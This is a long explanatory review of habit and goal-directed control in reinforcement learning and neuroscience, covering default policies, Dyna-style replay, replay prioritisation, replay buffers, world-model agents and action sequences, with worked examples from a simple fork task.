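The idea comes from data compression. A list of every turn a commuter makes in a year would be long. A rule such as "left at the corner", with a list of exceptions, is much shorter. A more detailed rule needs fewer exceptions but takes longer to state, and the minimum description length principle favors whichever combination is shortest overall. In the agent, the rule is a default policy π₀, and the behavior to describe is a control policy π that chooses every action. Training maximizes:

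expected reward − λ [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy. L(π | π₀) is the extra length needed to describe the control policy once the default is known, and the researchers measure it by KL(π, π₀). The default policy learns by imitating the control policy. Noise in its connections limits how much information they can hold, so it keeps only simple and frequent patterns. For a single choice with the default held fixed, the exponential formula again gives the best control policy, with π₀ as the prior.

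In one simulation, the agent moved through a grid to one of two goals, and a cue showed which one. One goal came up 90 percent of the time. With its control policy intact, the agent could reach either goal. When the researchers removed that policy, the agent always went to the frequent goal, because the default policy had learned to ignore the cue. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex make a similar error and travel to familiar places instead of the ones they were told to find.

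### Omission and contingency degradation

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues describe two tests of how the agent responds when pressing a lever is no longer rewarded. During training, pressing gave a reward of 1 half of the time, and the alternative, leisure, always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 training trials, the rewards changed for 750 trials, and the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed at the end.

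In the omission test, pressing the lever gave no reward, while leisure gave a reward of 1.1 half of the time and 0.1 otherwise. In the contingency degradation test, pressing gave no reward and leisure still gave 0.1. In animal experiments, contingency degradation usually means giving the reward whether or not the animal acts. The simulated version is simpler and closer to stopping the reward.

After degradation, agents that had trained longer persisted more in pressing, and removing the default policy weakened this effect. Moskovitz and colleagues compare the removal to damage in the rat's dorsolateral striatum, because such damage partly protects the animal from becoming inflexible.

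The exponential formula shows how a habit of this kind could grow. During training, pressing is worth 0.4 more than leisure on average. The researchers set the penalty weight for departing from the default at 0.1, so a default that favors neither action gives odds of about 55 to 1 for pressing. If the default then copied this policy exactly, the same difference in reward would raise the odds to about 3,000 to 1. The habit would get stronger even though the agent had learned nothing new about the reward. In the simulation, slow learning and the limit on complexity restrain this growth.

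The formula also implies that omission should break a habit much more easily than degradation. Leisure is better by 0.6 in the omission test, which multiplies the odds in its favor by about 400. It is better by only 0.1 in the degradation test, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. With a default that favors pressing by 10 to 1, the agent would still press on 79 percent of trials after degradation but on about 2 percent after omission.

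Neither test is an outcome devaluation experiment, because the agent has 750 trials to experience the new rewards. The results show that an old default can slow relearning, but not whether the agent would act on information about a reward before collecting it.

The theory also leaves open what each part of the agent will learn. In a two-step choice task, the researchers found a planning pattern in the control policy and a model-free pattern in the default policy only with carefully chosen settings. With many other settings, both policies showed mixtures, and either pattern could appear in either policy. People show mixtures too, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the model can produce so many patterns. Better evidence came from a task in which the rewards for two choices drifted over time. Rats tend to repeat earlier choices whether or not those choices were rewarded. The agent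 with a default policy did the same, but an agent trained only for reward did not.

### Learning a habit from one's own behavior

*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the habit as one of several policies that an agent considers. In active inference, the agent expects the outcomes it prefers and acts to make those expectations come true. It treats the policies as rival hypotheses about what it is doing. Most are sequences of actions planned for a particular time, but the habit always predicts the same next state from the current state, whatever the time or context.

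The agent learns this habit by observing its own goal-directed behavior and counting which state followed which. Reward affects the habit only by influencing what the agent does often. The agent then considers the habit alongside its plans when making each choice. A policy becomes more probable if the agent expects it to bring preferred outcomes or useful information, and the agent acts on a prediction averaged over all the policies.

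Such a habit can include looking before acting. Friston and colleagues give the example of an owl that cannot fly straight at a mouse because it does not know where the mouse is, so it first goes to a good vantage point. If this works repeatedly, going there can become part of the habit.

Counts also explain why old habits fade slowly. After 1,000 left turns and then 100 right turns at the fork, left turns still make up 91 percent of the record. But the habit is only one hypothesis, so a plan with a much better expected outcome can outweigh it even if the counts haven't changed.

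### When a habit helps with a new goal

A prior is useful if new goals resemble old ones. Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents to reach goals on squares of one color in a checkerboard grid, then moved the goals to squares of the other color. Agents with the complexity limit found a shortest path to a new goal in fewer trials than agents without it. The simple default kept what the routes had in common, such as how to get from room to room, and left out details specific to each goal.

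Habit also helps the maze agent by making its search smaller. The agent searches over only four numbers, which the movement network has already learned to turn into sensible movements, whereas a search through every possible sequence of small movements would be enormous. Han and colleagues trained 12 agents with equal rewards at both exits, so that they learned to use both. They then stopped all learning and gave the agents goals they had never trained on, such as reaching a point in the middle of the maze or seeing as little red as possible. The agents succeeded in most cases. In this test they acted on the goal-directed intention alone, so a strong habit could not outweigh it.

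The same prior slows the agent when the new goal requires behavior that training discouraged. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that simple defaults help on average, though they accept that some changes of reward make them harmful. A designer who changes an agent's objective cannot rely on that average, because the new objective may be meant to conflict with the habit.

### Gradual weights and abrupt switches

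Animals sometimes change their behavior abruptly, as the rats in a study by Mugan and colleagues did when the rule in their maze changed. A system that weighs evidence gradually can produce some abrupt changes if it always takes the most probable action. With λ at 0.05, the fork agent's probabilities change smoothly, but it switches from left to right when its estimate of the left reward drops below about 0.35.

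Averaging intentions works less well for a sudden switch. If a habit at −1 and a goal at +1 are equally precise, the combined intention is 0, which may lead straight ahead into the wall. The product of two bell-shaped distributions has a single peak, so it cannot represent "either left or right". Active inference with separate policies can represent both options, although it also averages their predictions before acting.

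A fuller explanation adds a hidden variable for whether the situation has changed. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 1 percent probability to a change, and each observation it then makes is ten times as likely after a change as before it. The probability rises to 9 percent after one observation, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three. If the agent uses a different prior for each situation, its behavior can change within a few trials. This is still inference, but the new variable performs much of an arbiter's function.

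This view and the competition account predict the same effects of lesions, so lesion studies do not distinguish between them. Group averages do not either, because a group that presses half as much after devaluation could consist of animals that all press half as much, or of some that stop and others that press as much as before. Repeated measurements of single animals could distinguish gradual weighting from switching, but the maze results only count the exits that 50 agents chose over two trials each.

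### Goals outside the training

An amortized posterior that never trained on a new goal still gives an answer, and nothing in its training ensures that the distribution will be wide enough to reflect its uncertainty. If an agent combined intentions by weighting each one by its precision, a wrong intention with high precision could outweigh a good one.

The maze agent avoids part of this problem by running a new search when it acts. This can mean evaluating up to 4,096 candidate intentions for one movement, compared with a single pass through a network. The search also relies on trained networks to predict what each intention will lead to, and the movement network can only carry out what some intention already produces. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may fail to reach places its habits never covered, and give the example of a player who tries to lose to a weaker opponent. They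 suggest further learning or a slower search through the movements themselves.

A designer can locate the fault by comparing the fast answer with a fresh search for the same goal. If only the fast answer leads to the old place, the amortized mapping is at fault. If the search leads there too, the designer can repeat it with an even prior, as with a tree search. At the fork, with correct values and λ at 0.1, this raises the probability of going right from 39 to 92 percent. An agent that still goes left must have an outdated value or prediction, or a movement network that cannot carry out the better action.

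## Cooperation between decisions: replay that trains habits

A search before every choice takes time, even with a good prior. An agent can avoid this delay by planning earlier, during rest or between actions, and storing the results in its cache. The world model then trains the habit through replay, which means learning from stored or imagined experience while the agent is not acting on it.

Such an agent needs no arbiter, because the cache chooses every action. But if a designer enters a new reward in the agent's world model, the agent keeps behaving as before until replay has updated the cache with it.

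### Sutton's Dyna algorithm

Richard Sutton developed the best-known algorithm of this kind, Dyna, and described several versions of it in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). The version called Dyna-Q keeps a stored value for every action in every state. In outline, it repeats these steps:

1. In the current state s, choose an action a, usually the one with the highest stored value.
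2. Take the action and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Apply the model-free update to Q(s, a), using r and the highest stored value in s′.
4. Record in the world model that action a in state s led to r and s′.
5. Pick a state and an action from memory, at random.
6. Look up in the world model which reward and next state would follow.
7. Update the cache as in line 3, as if this had just happened.
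8. Repeat lines 5 to 7 k times, then go back to line 1.

Lines 1 to 3 are ordinary model-free learning. Line 4 builds the world model, and lines 5 to 7 use it to plan, one imagined step at a time. Each imagined step changes only one stored value, but over many repetitions the values spread backward from the rewards to earlier states. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* calls the agent's behavior fully reactive, because no planning comes between perception and action.

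Sutton tested a related version in a small maze with a reward at the goal. This version stores a policy and the values of states separately. Without replay, the agent learned one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal, so halfway through its second trip it knew only the last step. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, it had learned much of the route by that point, and it generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

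### Replay at the fork

At the fork, the cache holds 1 for left and 0.5 for right. Suppose the left branch's reward drops to 0.25, someone updates the world model to match, and the agent then rests. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first replayed visit to the left lowers its stored value to 0.625, and the second lowers it to 0.4375. Left is now below right, so the agent turns right on its next trip, although it has never collected the lower reward. If the agent replays the two branches at random, its preference changes after four replays on average.

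Most agents have much more to replay. If the left turn is one of 200 actions in memory and the agent picks among them at random, it needs 400 replays on average to replay the left turn twice. With ten replays after each real action, that would take about 40 real actions.

The order of replay also matters when the reward is further away. Suppose ten steps lead from the fork to the reward, and each replay corrects a stored value completely. Replaying the steps backward from the reward corrects all ten values in ten updates. Replaying them forward corrects only one more value on each pass, starting with the one nearest the reward, so it takes ten passes, or 100 updates.

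The replay account therefore predicts that persistence depends on time for replay as well as on the amount of training. Rest between devaluation and the test should make an animal more sensitive to the devaluation. The rats that kept pressing after 500 rewarded presses are hard to reconcile with this prediction, because they had to recover from their illness before the test, which should have given them time for replay. They may not have replayed the lever press while away from the lever. Or their habit may have been only a tendency to respond, as Thorndike thought, with no stored value for replay to lower.

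### Mazes that change

Replay can only train habits on what the world model contains. Sutton examined this in two mazes that changed without warning, using ten imagined steps per real step. In one, he blocked the short path to the goal after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q found the new path after about 800 more steps, but the version with a separate policy received almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps. Sutton does not explain the difference in detail, but the version with a separate policy may have kept practicing the blocked route because it chose its imagined actions with its current policy, while Dyna-Q chose them at random.

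In the other maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old path stayed open. Ordinary Dyna-Q never found the shortcut, because its memory of the old path was still correct and nothing prompted it to look elsewhere. Only a version with an exploration bonus took it. The bonus for each action was proportional to the square root of the time since the agent last tried it. Replay also spread this bonus backward, so the agent could plan a route to a place it had not checked for a long time. While the maze stayed the same, the bonus slightly lowered the agent's rate of reward.

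### Revaluation without a complete trip

Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for signs of Dyna in people. Their task began with a choice between two images, A and B. A led to a green screen and B to a blue one, where people chose between two more images. The participants learned about the task in separate parts:

- They first learned which screen followed each image, without any rewards.
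- They then made 20 choices between A and B alone. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent.
- They next made choices on the green and blue screens alone, usually 30 in total. The green images paid 1 or 2 cents, and the blue ones 10 or 25.
- Finally, they made ten more choices between A and B, without seeing what they earned.

No one earned rewards on both screens in a single trip, so a purely model-free learner cannot connect B with the 25 cents and should keep choosing A. A perfect planner should also keep choosing A, because the final choices paid only their own 1 or 2 cents. Dyna predicts a shift to B. While people learn about the blue screen, replay adds that screen's best reward to the stored value of B, which rises toward 26 cents, compared with 4 cents for A. This stored value still includes the 25 cents when the second choice is no longer available.

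Four experiments with students tested this prediction. Some participants had to count high-pitched tones during part of the task, which takes up working memory and should leave less capacity for replay or planning.

| Condition | Chose B at first | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No counting | 12% | 56% |
| Counting while learning the later rewards | 11% | 41% |
| Counting, with 50 choices on the later screens | 10% | 54% |
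| Counting, then no rest | 12% | 40% |
| Counting, then three minutes of rest | 11% | 54% |
| Counting only during the final choices | 8% | 48% |
| No counting, comparison group for the row above | 10% | 46% |

Counting while learning reduced the shift to B, and either more practice or a short rest with piano music restored it. The effect of rest is the most specific evidence for replay, because the rested group received no new information.

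Gershman and colleagues also tested another explanation, that people mistakenly planned two steps ahead in the final phase because the initial instructions had told them to consider the rewards on the next screen. They moved the counting task to that phase, where it should have disrupted such planning. The task made no clear difference in either of two groups of 40 and 92 people, even when the instructions stated that payment did not depend on later choices. A Bayesian analysis favored no effect over an effect by factors of about 4 and 5, which is moderate evidence.

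People might also have used the rest to decide consciously that B was the better image. That would still be planning before the choice, but it wouldn't require a model-free cache. Gershman and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out every competitive theory. Their simulations reproduced the pattern by assuming two replays per trial when people weren't counting and one when they were. This shows that Dyna can explain the results, but not that people replayed anything.

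### Giving credit after the fact

A world model can also correct cached values as soon as a reward arrives, rather than later during rest. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella on a summer's day and gets caught in heavy rain. Simple reinforcement would strengthen the habit of carrying an umbrella in summer. A person who knows that rain is more common in winter might instead strengthen the habit of carrying one in winter.

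Their experiment tested this with shapes that had no effect on the outcome. People chose between two colored shapes, and only the color affected which pair of gray shapes came next. Each color led to its usual pair 70 percent of the time. After each trial, participants rated how rewarding one of the colored shapes currently was, with its color replaced by gray. They had no reason to rate any shape above another, so the ratings could show what value the shapes had picked up during the task.

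Among the 26 people analyzed, a shape's rating rose if it had led to a reward the last time it was chosen, and rose more if that reward had followed the color's usual transition rather than a rare one. A purely model-free learner would not make that distinction, because it has no record of which transitions are usual. On a percentile scale, the simple effect of reward was 8.8 points and the effect that depended on the transition was 5.5. The transition-dependent effect did not appear when the researchers left out the explanation of how the task worked. In further checks, the researchers found no sign that people were working out the values when they gave the ratings. This is good evidence that knowledge of a task can shape stored values, but ratings of irrelevant shapes are quite different from habitual actions.

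In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019) found a similar influence on choices. Forty people chose objects that each opened two rooms in a castle, where they might find treasure. On every third trial, they chose a pair of objects, and an invisible ghost picked one of the two. Both objects opened the first room, so only the second room revealed which one the ghost had picked. In later choices, model-free learning was stronger for the object the ghost had picked than for the one it had rejected. People's knowledge of the castle had therefore influenced which habit the treasure strengthened.

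These experiments also suggest how a wrong world model could create a bad habit. If a person believes that the wrong object opened the room, the reward strengthens the choice of that object, even though the reward was real.

### Replay in the brain

Replay has a likely counterpart in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Some hippocampal cells are active when a rat is in a particular place. While the rat rests or sleeps, these cells fire again in sequences that trace paths through a maze, much faster than the rat could run them. Gershman and colleagues cite recordings from sleeping rats in which this replay coincided with activity in the ventral striatum, which could be how replay affects stored values. They acknowledge that there was no direct neural evidence for the complete Dyna arrangement.

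Replay during rest may have a different effect from replay during a task. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) recorded the magnetic fields of 40 people's brains while they moved between eight images to collect points. People made one move on some trials and two on others, and the best first move usually depended on how many moves they had. The researchers measured flexibility by how well people adjusted to the number of moves. Partway through, the researchers changed the points for each image, and later told participants that some images had swapped places.

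The more flexible people coped better with both changes. They also showed more replay during the task, especially after surprising outcomes. In this replay, they retraced the move they had just made, and people who had replayed a move were somewhat more likely to change it later. Less flexible people showed more replay during rest, and they replayed the paths they had previously preferred.

Rest therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two studies. It helped Gershman's participants act on what they had just learned about the later screens, while in Eldar's study replay during rest was associated with inflexible behavior. This may be because rest strengthens whatever the world model or memory contains. Gershman's participants rested after learning the new rewards. If people rest before the rewards change, replay may only prepare them better for the old ones. But Eldar and colleagues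 did not manipulate replay, so it may not have caused the inflexibility. People who had already settled into one path may have replayed it more because they had taken it more.

### Which memory to replay

Dyna picks memories at random, which wastes most of its replays if only a few stored values are wrong. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for the best order. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, explain and extend it. The rule gives each possible replay a priority:

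priority(s, a) = gain(s, a) × need(s)

Gain measures how much a replay would improve the agent's choices in state s. If π_old and π_new are the policies before and after the replay, and Q_new holds the updated values, then:

gain(s, a) = Σ [ π_new(x | s) − π_old(x | s) ] Q_new(s, x)

The sum runs over the actions x available in s. Need is the expected number of future visits to s under the agent's current policy, with later visits counting for less. The product is how much the replay would add to the agent's expected reward from its current state. The agent performs the replay with the highest priority first and stops when no replay is worth the time.

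At the fork, a replay that fully corrects the left value, from 1 to 0.25, makes the agent go right, for a gain of 0.25. If the agent is about to reach the fork once, the need is 1 and the priority is 0.25. A correction that gains 2 at a place with a need of 0.05 has a priority of 0.1, so the agent should correct the value at the fork first. Old behavior should therefore last longest in places the agent expects to visit rarely.

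The rule can also miss a correction that takes several steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first replay lowers the value of left only to 0.625. An agent that always chooses the highest-valued action would still turn left, so this replay has no gain. The agent might therefore never perform the second replay, which would change its choice. The one-step rule for the value of computation fails in the same way. Correcting values fully, or evaluating whole sequences of replays at once, avoids the problem.

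Need has a different weakness, because it depends on the old policy. Suppose the agent turns right only once in 100 visits, and a new option beyond the right turn raises what it could earn there from 0.5 to 2. The gain from learning this is 1.5, but the need is 0.01, so the priority is only 0.015. An improvement of 0.02 on the left path would be replayed first, because the agent almost always goes left. A habit can therefore keep replay on familiar paths and delay the discovery of something better.

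Antonov and Dayan point out that the original rule also assumes the agent knows its environment. Their extension makes the agent's uncertainty part of its state, so it can replay imagined discoveries as well as known outcomes. In their main example, one slot machine pays with a known probability of 0.51. The other has an expected probability of 0.5, but the agent is very unsure of it. The original rule favors the known machine, while the extended rule favors the uncertain one because a win there would change what the agent does next.

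A small calculation shows why. Suppose the agent has two pulls, and every payoff probability for the unknown machine is equally likely. Two pulls of the known machine earn 1.02 on average. If the agent tries the unknown machine first, a win raises that machine's expected payoff probability to two thirds, so the agent stays with it. After a loss, the agent switches to the known machine. This strategy earns an average of 0.5 on the first pull and about 0.59 on the second, or 1.09 in total.

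Exploratory replay could help an agent find a changed reward that its world model does not yet contain. It would work like Sutton's bonus for neglected actions, but would also consider how useful the discovery would be. The original replay rule has explained several patterns of replay in rodents and people. The extension to exploratory replay has been tested mainly in simulations, and most of its predictions still need experiments.

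### When the memory is out of date

Replay with old data can strengthen a habit after it has stopped being useful. Dyna-Q with a simple table avoids much of this problem because one new trip to the left replaces the old reward in the table. Many later agents keep a replay buffer, a large store of past experience that they sample at random. After the reward at the fork changes, the buffer contains some visits to the left with a reward of 1 and some with a reward of 0.25.

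If a fraction f of the replayed visits is new, the average reward over all replayed visits is 1 − 0.75f, which falls below 0.5 only when f is greater than two thirds. With a low learning rate, the stored value settles near this average, so the agent keeps turning left until f passes two thirds. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value fluctuates more. Two new samples lower it from 1 to 0.4375, and a single old one then raises it to about 0.72.

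Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 old visits to the left when the reward falls, and the agent learns slowly and only from replay. The number of new visits the agent needs depends on how it discards old visits.

| What the buffer keeps | New visits before left falls below right |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2,001 |
| The latest 1,000 visits | 667 |
| The latest 10 visits to the left branch | 7 |

Without replay, an agent that learned from each trip at a learning rate of 0.1 would need eleven trips. A buffer full of old visits is therefore much worse than no replay.

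A smaller buffer only partly solves the problem. If it keeps the latest visits regardless of branch, repeated trips to the left push out every memory of the right. A table would still hold the value of the right branch, but a neural network that trains only on left turns may lose it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent needs to forget the old reward on the left and keep all its other memories.

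*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by deleting old experiences only from states similar to those in new ones. When the agent adds an experience, the program counts the stored experiences from similar states and, if there are already enough, removes the oldest. It judges similarity with a neural network that learned early in training to give similar codes to states one action apart.

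The researchers tested the method in tasks with two goals. During training, the first goal gave a reward of 4 and the second gave 2. The first goal's reward then fell to 1, and after that the agent could gather experience only near that goal. An ordinary buffer therefore either kept the old rewards or lost experiences from the rest of the task. In a grid world with 256 states, agents with very large ordinary buffers did well briefly, while most of their samples near the first goal were new and some samples from elsewhere remained. They got worse again as they lost the samples from elsewhere. The agent with local forgetting stayed close to the best possible performance and stored only about 26,000 experiences, compared with up to 1.8 million in the ordinary buffers.

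### Agents that train on imagined experience

Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, takes Dyna's idea further. The agent trains a neural network as a world model on stored experience. It uses this model to generate imagined sequences of states and rewards, and trains its policy on them. When it acts, it uses the policy directly. A changed reward therefore has to get from the stored experience into the world model, and from there into the policy. Old stored data can affect the world model and, through it, the policy, even if the policy trains only on freshly imagined experience.

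Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues examined the rewards predicted by DreamerV2's world model after the agent had learned to steer a simulated arm to one of two targets. With a large ordinary buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the target whose reward had changed, which is the average of the old reward (4) and the new one (1). This was still more than the reward of 2 at the other target. With a small buffer, the model correctly predicted 1 but had forgotten the other target's reward. With local forgetting, it predicted both rewards well, and the agent's behavior adapted too.

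The same remedy worked for PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans each action with its world model. PlaNet has no learned policy, so its original failure must have come from the world model rather than an outdated habit. Dreamer also needs a correct world model, but that may not be enough, because its policy needs time to train on the new imagined rewards.

These tests changed only the rewards and used small environments that the agents could easily explore. Reaching a target with the arm took about 25 actions on average. If a change also alters how states connect, the measure of similarity may become outdated. The 2023 results also do not show how well local forgetting would work in later successors to Dreamer, such as Dreamer 4 (2025).

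Local forgetting also requires the agent to visit the changed place, since only a new experience there removes an old one. A designer who chose the new objective does not have to wait for that visit. If the reward can be calculated from the stored states and actions, the designer can replace the old rewards in the buffer, retrain the world model's reward predictions, and let the agent train on imagined experience before it acts again. At the fork, every stored visit to the left would then have a reward of 0.25, and two replays with a learning rate of 0.5 would be enough to stop the agent from turning left. If the agent acts before those replays, it will still turn left, even with the corrected rewards in its memory.

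## Hierarchy: goals that select learned action sequences

In the hierarchy account, a goal-directed process chooses what to do, and habits supply practiced ways of doing it. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker who decides to make tea and then puts the teabag in the pot, adds hot water and pours, without deciding on each step.

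An agent organized this way could choose the right course of action for a new goal but carry it out in a way that served the old one.

### Habits as action sequences

*Habits, action sequences, and reinforcement learning* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2012) proposed that a habit is a sequence of actions that practice has joined into one unit. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) illustrates this with a person choosing between two restaurants, one of them across the road. The goal-directed process compares the restaurants. If it selects the one across the road, it starts the habit of crossing. The person then walks to the crossing point, looks left and crosses, always in that order and without evaluating the steps along the way. Once the sequence ends, the goal-directed process resumes and chooses from the menu.

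Under this proposal, habits are fast because their later steps involve no choice. The brain also doesn't need a separate arbiter, because the planner can compare sequences with single actions just as it compares single actions with each other.

Planning also requires less computation. A task with twelve steps and two possible actions at each step has 4,096 possible action sequences. An agent that plans in units of four steps, with two units to choose from each time, has to compare only eight. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, argue that goal-directed action needs such units to cope with real-life situations, though they accept that using them makes it less flexible than deliberating step by step.

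The 2012 paper also identifies a weakness in the rival idea that habits are stored values. Habitual actions change little when the relation between action and reward changes. If the agent relied on stored values, such a change would produce a series of prediction errors, and the agent would adjust. A fixed sequence has no values for its separate steps that these errors could correct.

The rats that kept pressing a lever for a devalued food seem harder to explain, because a rat that chooses the sequence "press, then go to the tray" to get food should stop choosing it once the food is bad. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that the planner values the sequence as a whole and does not update this value when an outcome inside the sequence becomes better or worse. Their explanation therefore requires the sequence to include getting the food. If it ended with the press, the planner should still respond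 to the food's lower value.

Brain recordings give some support to the idea that the dorsolateral striatum joins actions into units. *Investigating habits* reports that as animals practice a maze, activity in this region becomes more pronounced at the beginning and end of the behavior. The review adds that joining actions could disconnect even those close to the reward from the reward's value. In the model of Daw and colleagues, by contrast, such actions tend to stay under the planner's control.

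Balleine and Dezfouli describe behavioral evidence that one step can trigger the next. Rats learned to alternate between two actions that earned different foods, so the first food regularly came just before the second action. The experimenters then withheld both foods until the rats stopped responding, and gave them one food for free. The first food brought back the second action rather than the one that had earned it. This happened even when the free food had lost its value, so the food was acting as a signal for the next step.

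Evaluation still had some influence in these experiments. The rats performed the second action less vigorously when the food it earned had lost its value. Balleine and Dezfouli therefore allow, in the later version of their theory, an evaluation to strengthen or block an action after a signal has selected it. This makes the theory more realistic but weakens the claim that the later steps of a habit run without evaluation.

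### A test with two keys

The 2013 experiment tested the sequence account against a flat arrangement, in which an arbiter chooses between habit and planning at every step. Fifteen people completed 270 trials each. In each trial, they first pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines. Each key brought up its usual machine 70 percent of the time and the other machine 30 percent. They then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine. Each key on each machine paid out with probability 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed often enough to keep people searching.

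Suppose someone presses left, reaches one of two machines, presses right, and wins. On the next trial she presses left again, but the other machine appears. Under a flat arbiter, she makes a new decision at this machine, and her win on the first machine gives her no reason to press right. If she is repeating a sequence, she presses right whichever machine appears.

People tended to repeat the second key in exactly this situation, when they had won on the previous trial and pressed the same first key again. Neither condition had a reliable effect by itself. If people had simply come to like a winning key on any machine, a win alone should have made them repeat it. After a win, they were also faster when they completed the sequence than when they switched to the other key. There was no such difference after a loss, so switching keys does not itself explain the slower responses after a win.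 A statistical comparison of how well the two kinds of model fit all the choices favored the hierarchical kind with a probability of 0.99.

Researchers using similar tasks had treated a tendency to repeat a rewarded first choice, even after an unusual transition, as a sign of model-free learning. Dezfouli and Balleine reproduced this tendency in a simulation that used planning to select both single actions and sequences, with no cached values for single actions. They concluded that sequences alone could explain the habits in this task, although they could not tell from their data whether people valued the sequences by planning or by model-free learning.

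Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, found a limit to this argument. Every trial in the 2013 task ended either with money or without, so a planner who ignored the machine would learn only that "left, right" had won. Morris and Cushman instead gave between −5 and 5 points and showed a different final picture for each combination of machine and key. From the picture, a planner can tell which machine was reached and work out which first key usually leads there. Planning with sequences then no longer produces the apparent model-free pattern.

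The 96 people in their analysis showed that pattern anyway, along with the signs of sequences that the earlier study had found. In a second experiment, with 197 people, both first choices led to the same third state one time in five. A planner cannot use a reward in that state to judge which first choice is better. People were still more likely to repeat their first choice after a high reward there, which suggests model-free learning. But unlike rewards on ordinary trials, these rewards did not make people repeat the whole sequence, which suggests they selected sequences by planning.

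These results support the claim that people plan with sequences, but not that all habits are sequences. The evidence for sequences was also uneven. In the first experiment, the best-fitting model, which included sequences, had a 0.60 probability of being the most common among participants, but a model without them had a probability of 0.40.

### Sequences under time pressure

In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly a practiced sequence influences a choice made partway through it. Over two days, 100 people saw targets appear in one of four boxes and had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half the blocks, the targets repeated a twelve-position sequence, which people went through about 280 times without being told about it.

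On about 15 percent of trials, two targets appeared and people could choose between them. Two of the boxes paid out 80 percent of the time and the other two 20 percent, and people knew which boxes were better. During the repeating order, one of the two targets was always the next in the sequence.

| Trials with one better and one worse target | Better target chosen, day 1 | Better target chosen, day 2 |
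|---|---|---|
| Sequence led to the better target | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| No repeating sequence | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Sequence led to the worse target | 75.0% | 68.1% |

Practice strengthened both the help and the interference. The sequence also had more influence on the choices of people who gained more speed from it. But even on the second day, when the sequence led to the worse target, people chose the better one about two thirds of the time, so most of them could depart from the sequence within 600 milliseconds.

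Another result is difficult to reconcile with a sequence that runs without evaluation, which should have had the same influence whether the targets were in good or poor boxes. People followed the sequence 64 percent of the time when both targets were in poor boxes, but only 50 percent of the time, which is chance, when both were in good boxes. The experiment also tests only the second half of the hierarchy account, because the targets had led participants through the sequence and they had never chosen it to reach a goal.

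Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, replicated the main finding with 60 people. They measured the habit by counting how often each key had followed the two keys before it, regardless of reward. Models that included this count predicted people's choices better than models based only on learned reward values. Half of the participants showed substantial evidence of reducing the habit's influence when it conflicted with their goal, but models with this adjustment were only slightly better on average.

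### When habit selects the goal

Conversely, *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that habit may select a goal and planning may then work out how to reach it. This saves effort when there are many possible goals, because the person plans a route to only one of them. The evidence came from a choice task with the same logic as the later experiment with a shared third state. A reward that should not affect a planner's next choice still affected people's choices. To show that such a reward has strengthened a goal and not just a key press, an experiment has to offer a different action that leads to the same goal.

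The two arrangements lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose that habit selects the goal "reach the end of the left branch" at the fork, with a stored value of 1. If the usual path is blocked, the agent plans a way around. If the reward falls to 0.25, it still goes left. An agent that chooses its goals by planning and pursues them by habit would switch to the right branch as soon as its estimate of the left reward changed, but it might walk into an obstacle on a familiar path.

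Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell an example of the second kind of mistake. A professor walks toward the doorway he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovations. He still has the goal of getting into the building but follows an outdated route. When he notices his mistake, he heads for an open doorway.

Wood and colleagues point out that in most modern accounts, familiar surroundings trigger a habit directly. Dezfouli and Balleine hold that a familiar sight triggers the next step only if the goal-directed process has already started the sequence. The professor's mistake fits both views, because he wanted to get to his office. If he also turned toward the doorway when walking past it to lunch, the sight alone would have triggered the habit.

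### Options

Reinforcement learning has a general description of such units. An option is a learned course of action with a starting condition and a stopping condition, which an agent chooses as a unit. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined it in 1999 by three parts:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent can start the option.
- The inner policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s while the option runs.
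- The termination condition β(s) gives the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state s.

For example, an option for leaving a room can start anywhere in the room. Its inner policy leads to the door, and it stops with probability 1 on the other side. A single action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options with the same method.

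To plan with an option, the agent also needs a model of the option's outcome. This consists of R(s, o), the total reward the agent expects while option o runs from state s, and P(s′ | s, o), the probability that the option stops in state s′. The value of starting the option is then:

Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′)

This is a one-step lookahead in which the step may contain many actions. (The full version also gives less weight to later rewards.) The agent saves time by not considering the states in between, but it may therefore fail to notice that something there has changed.

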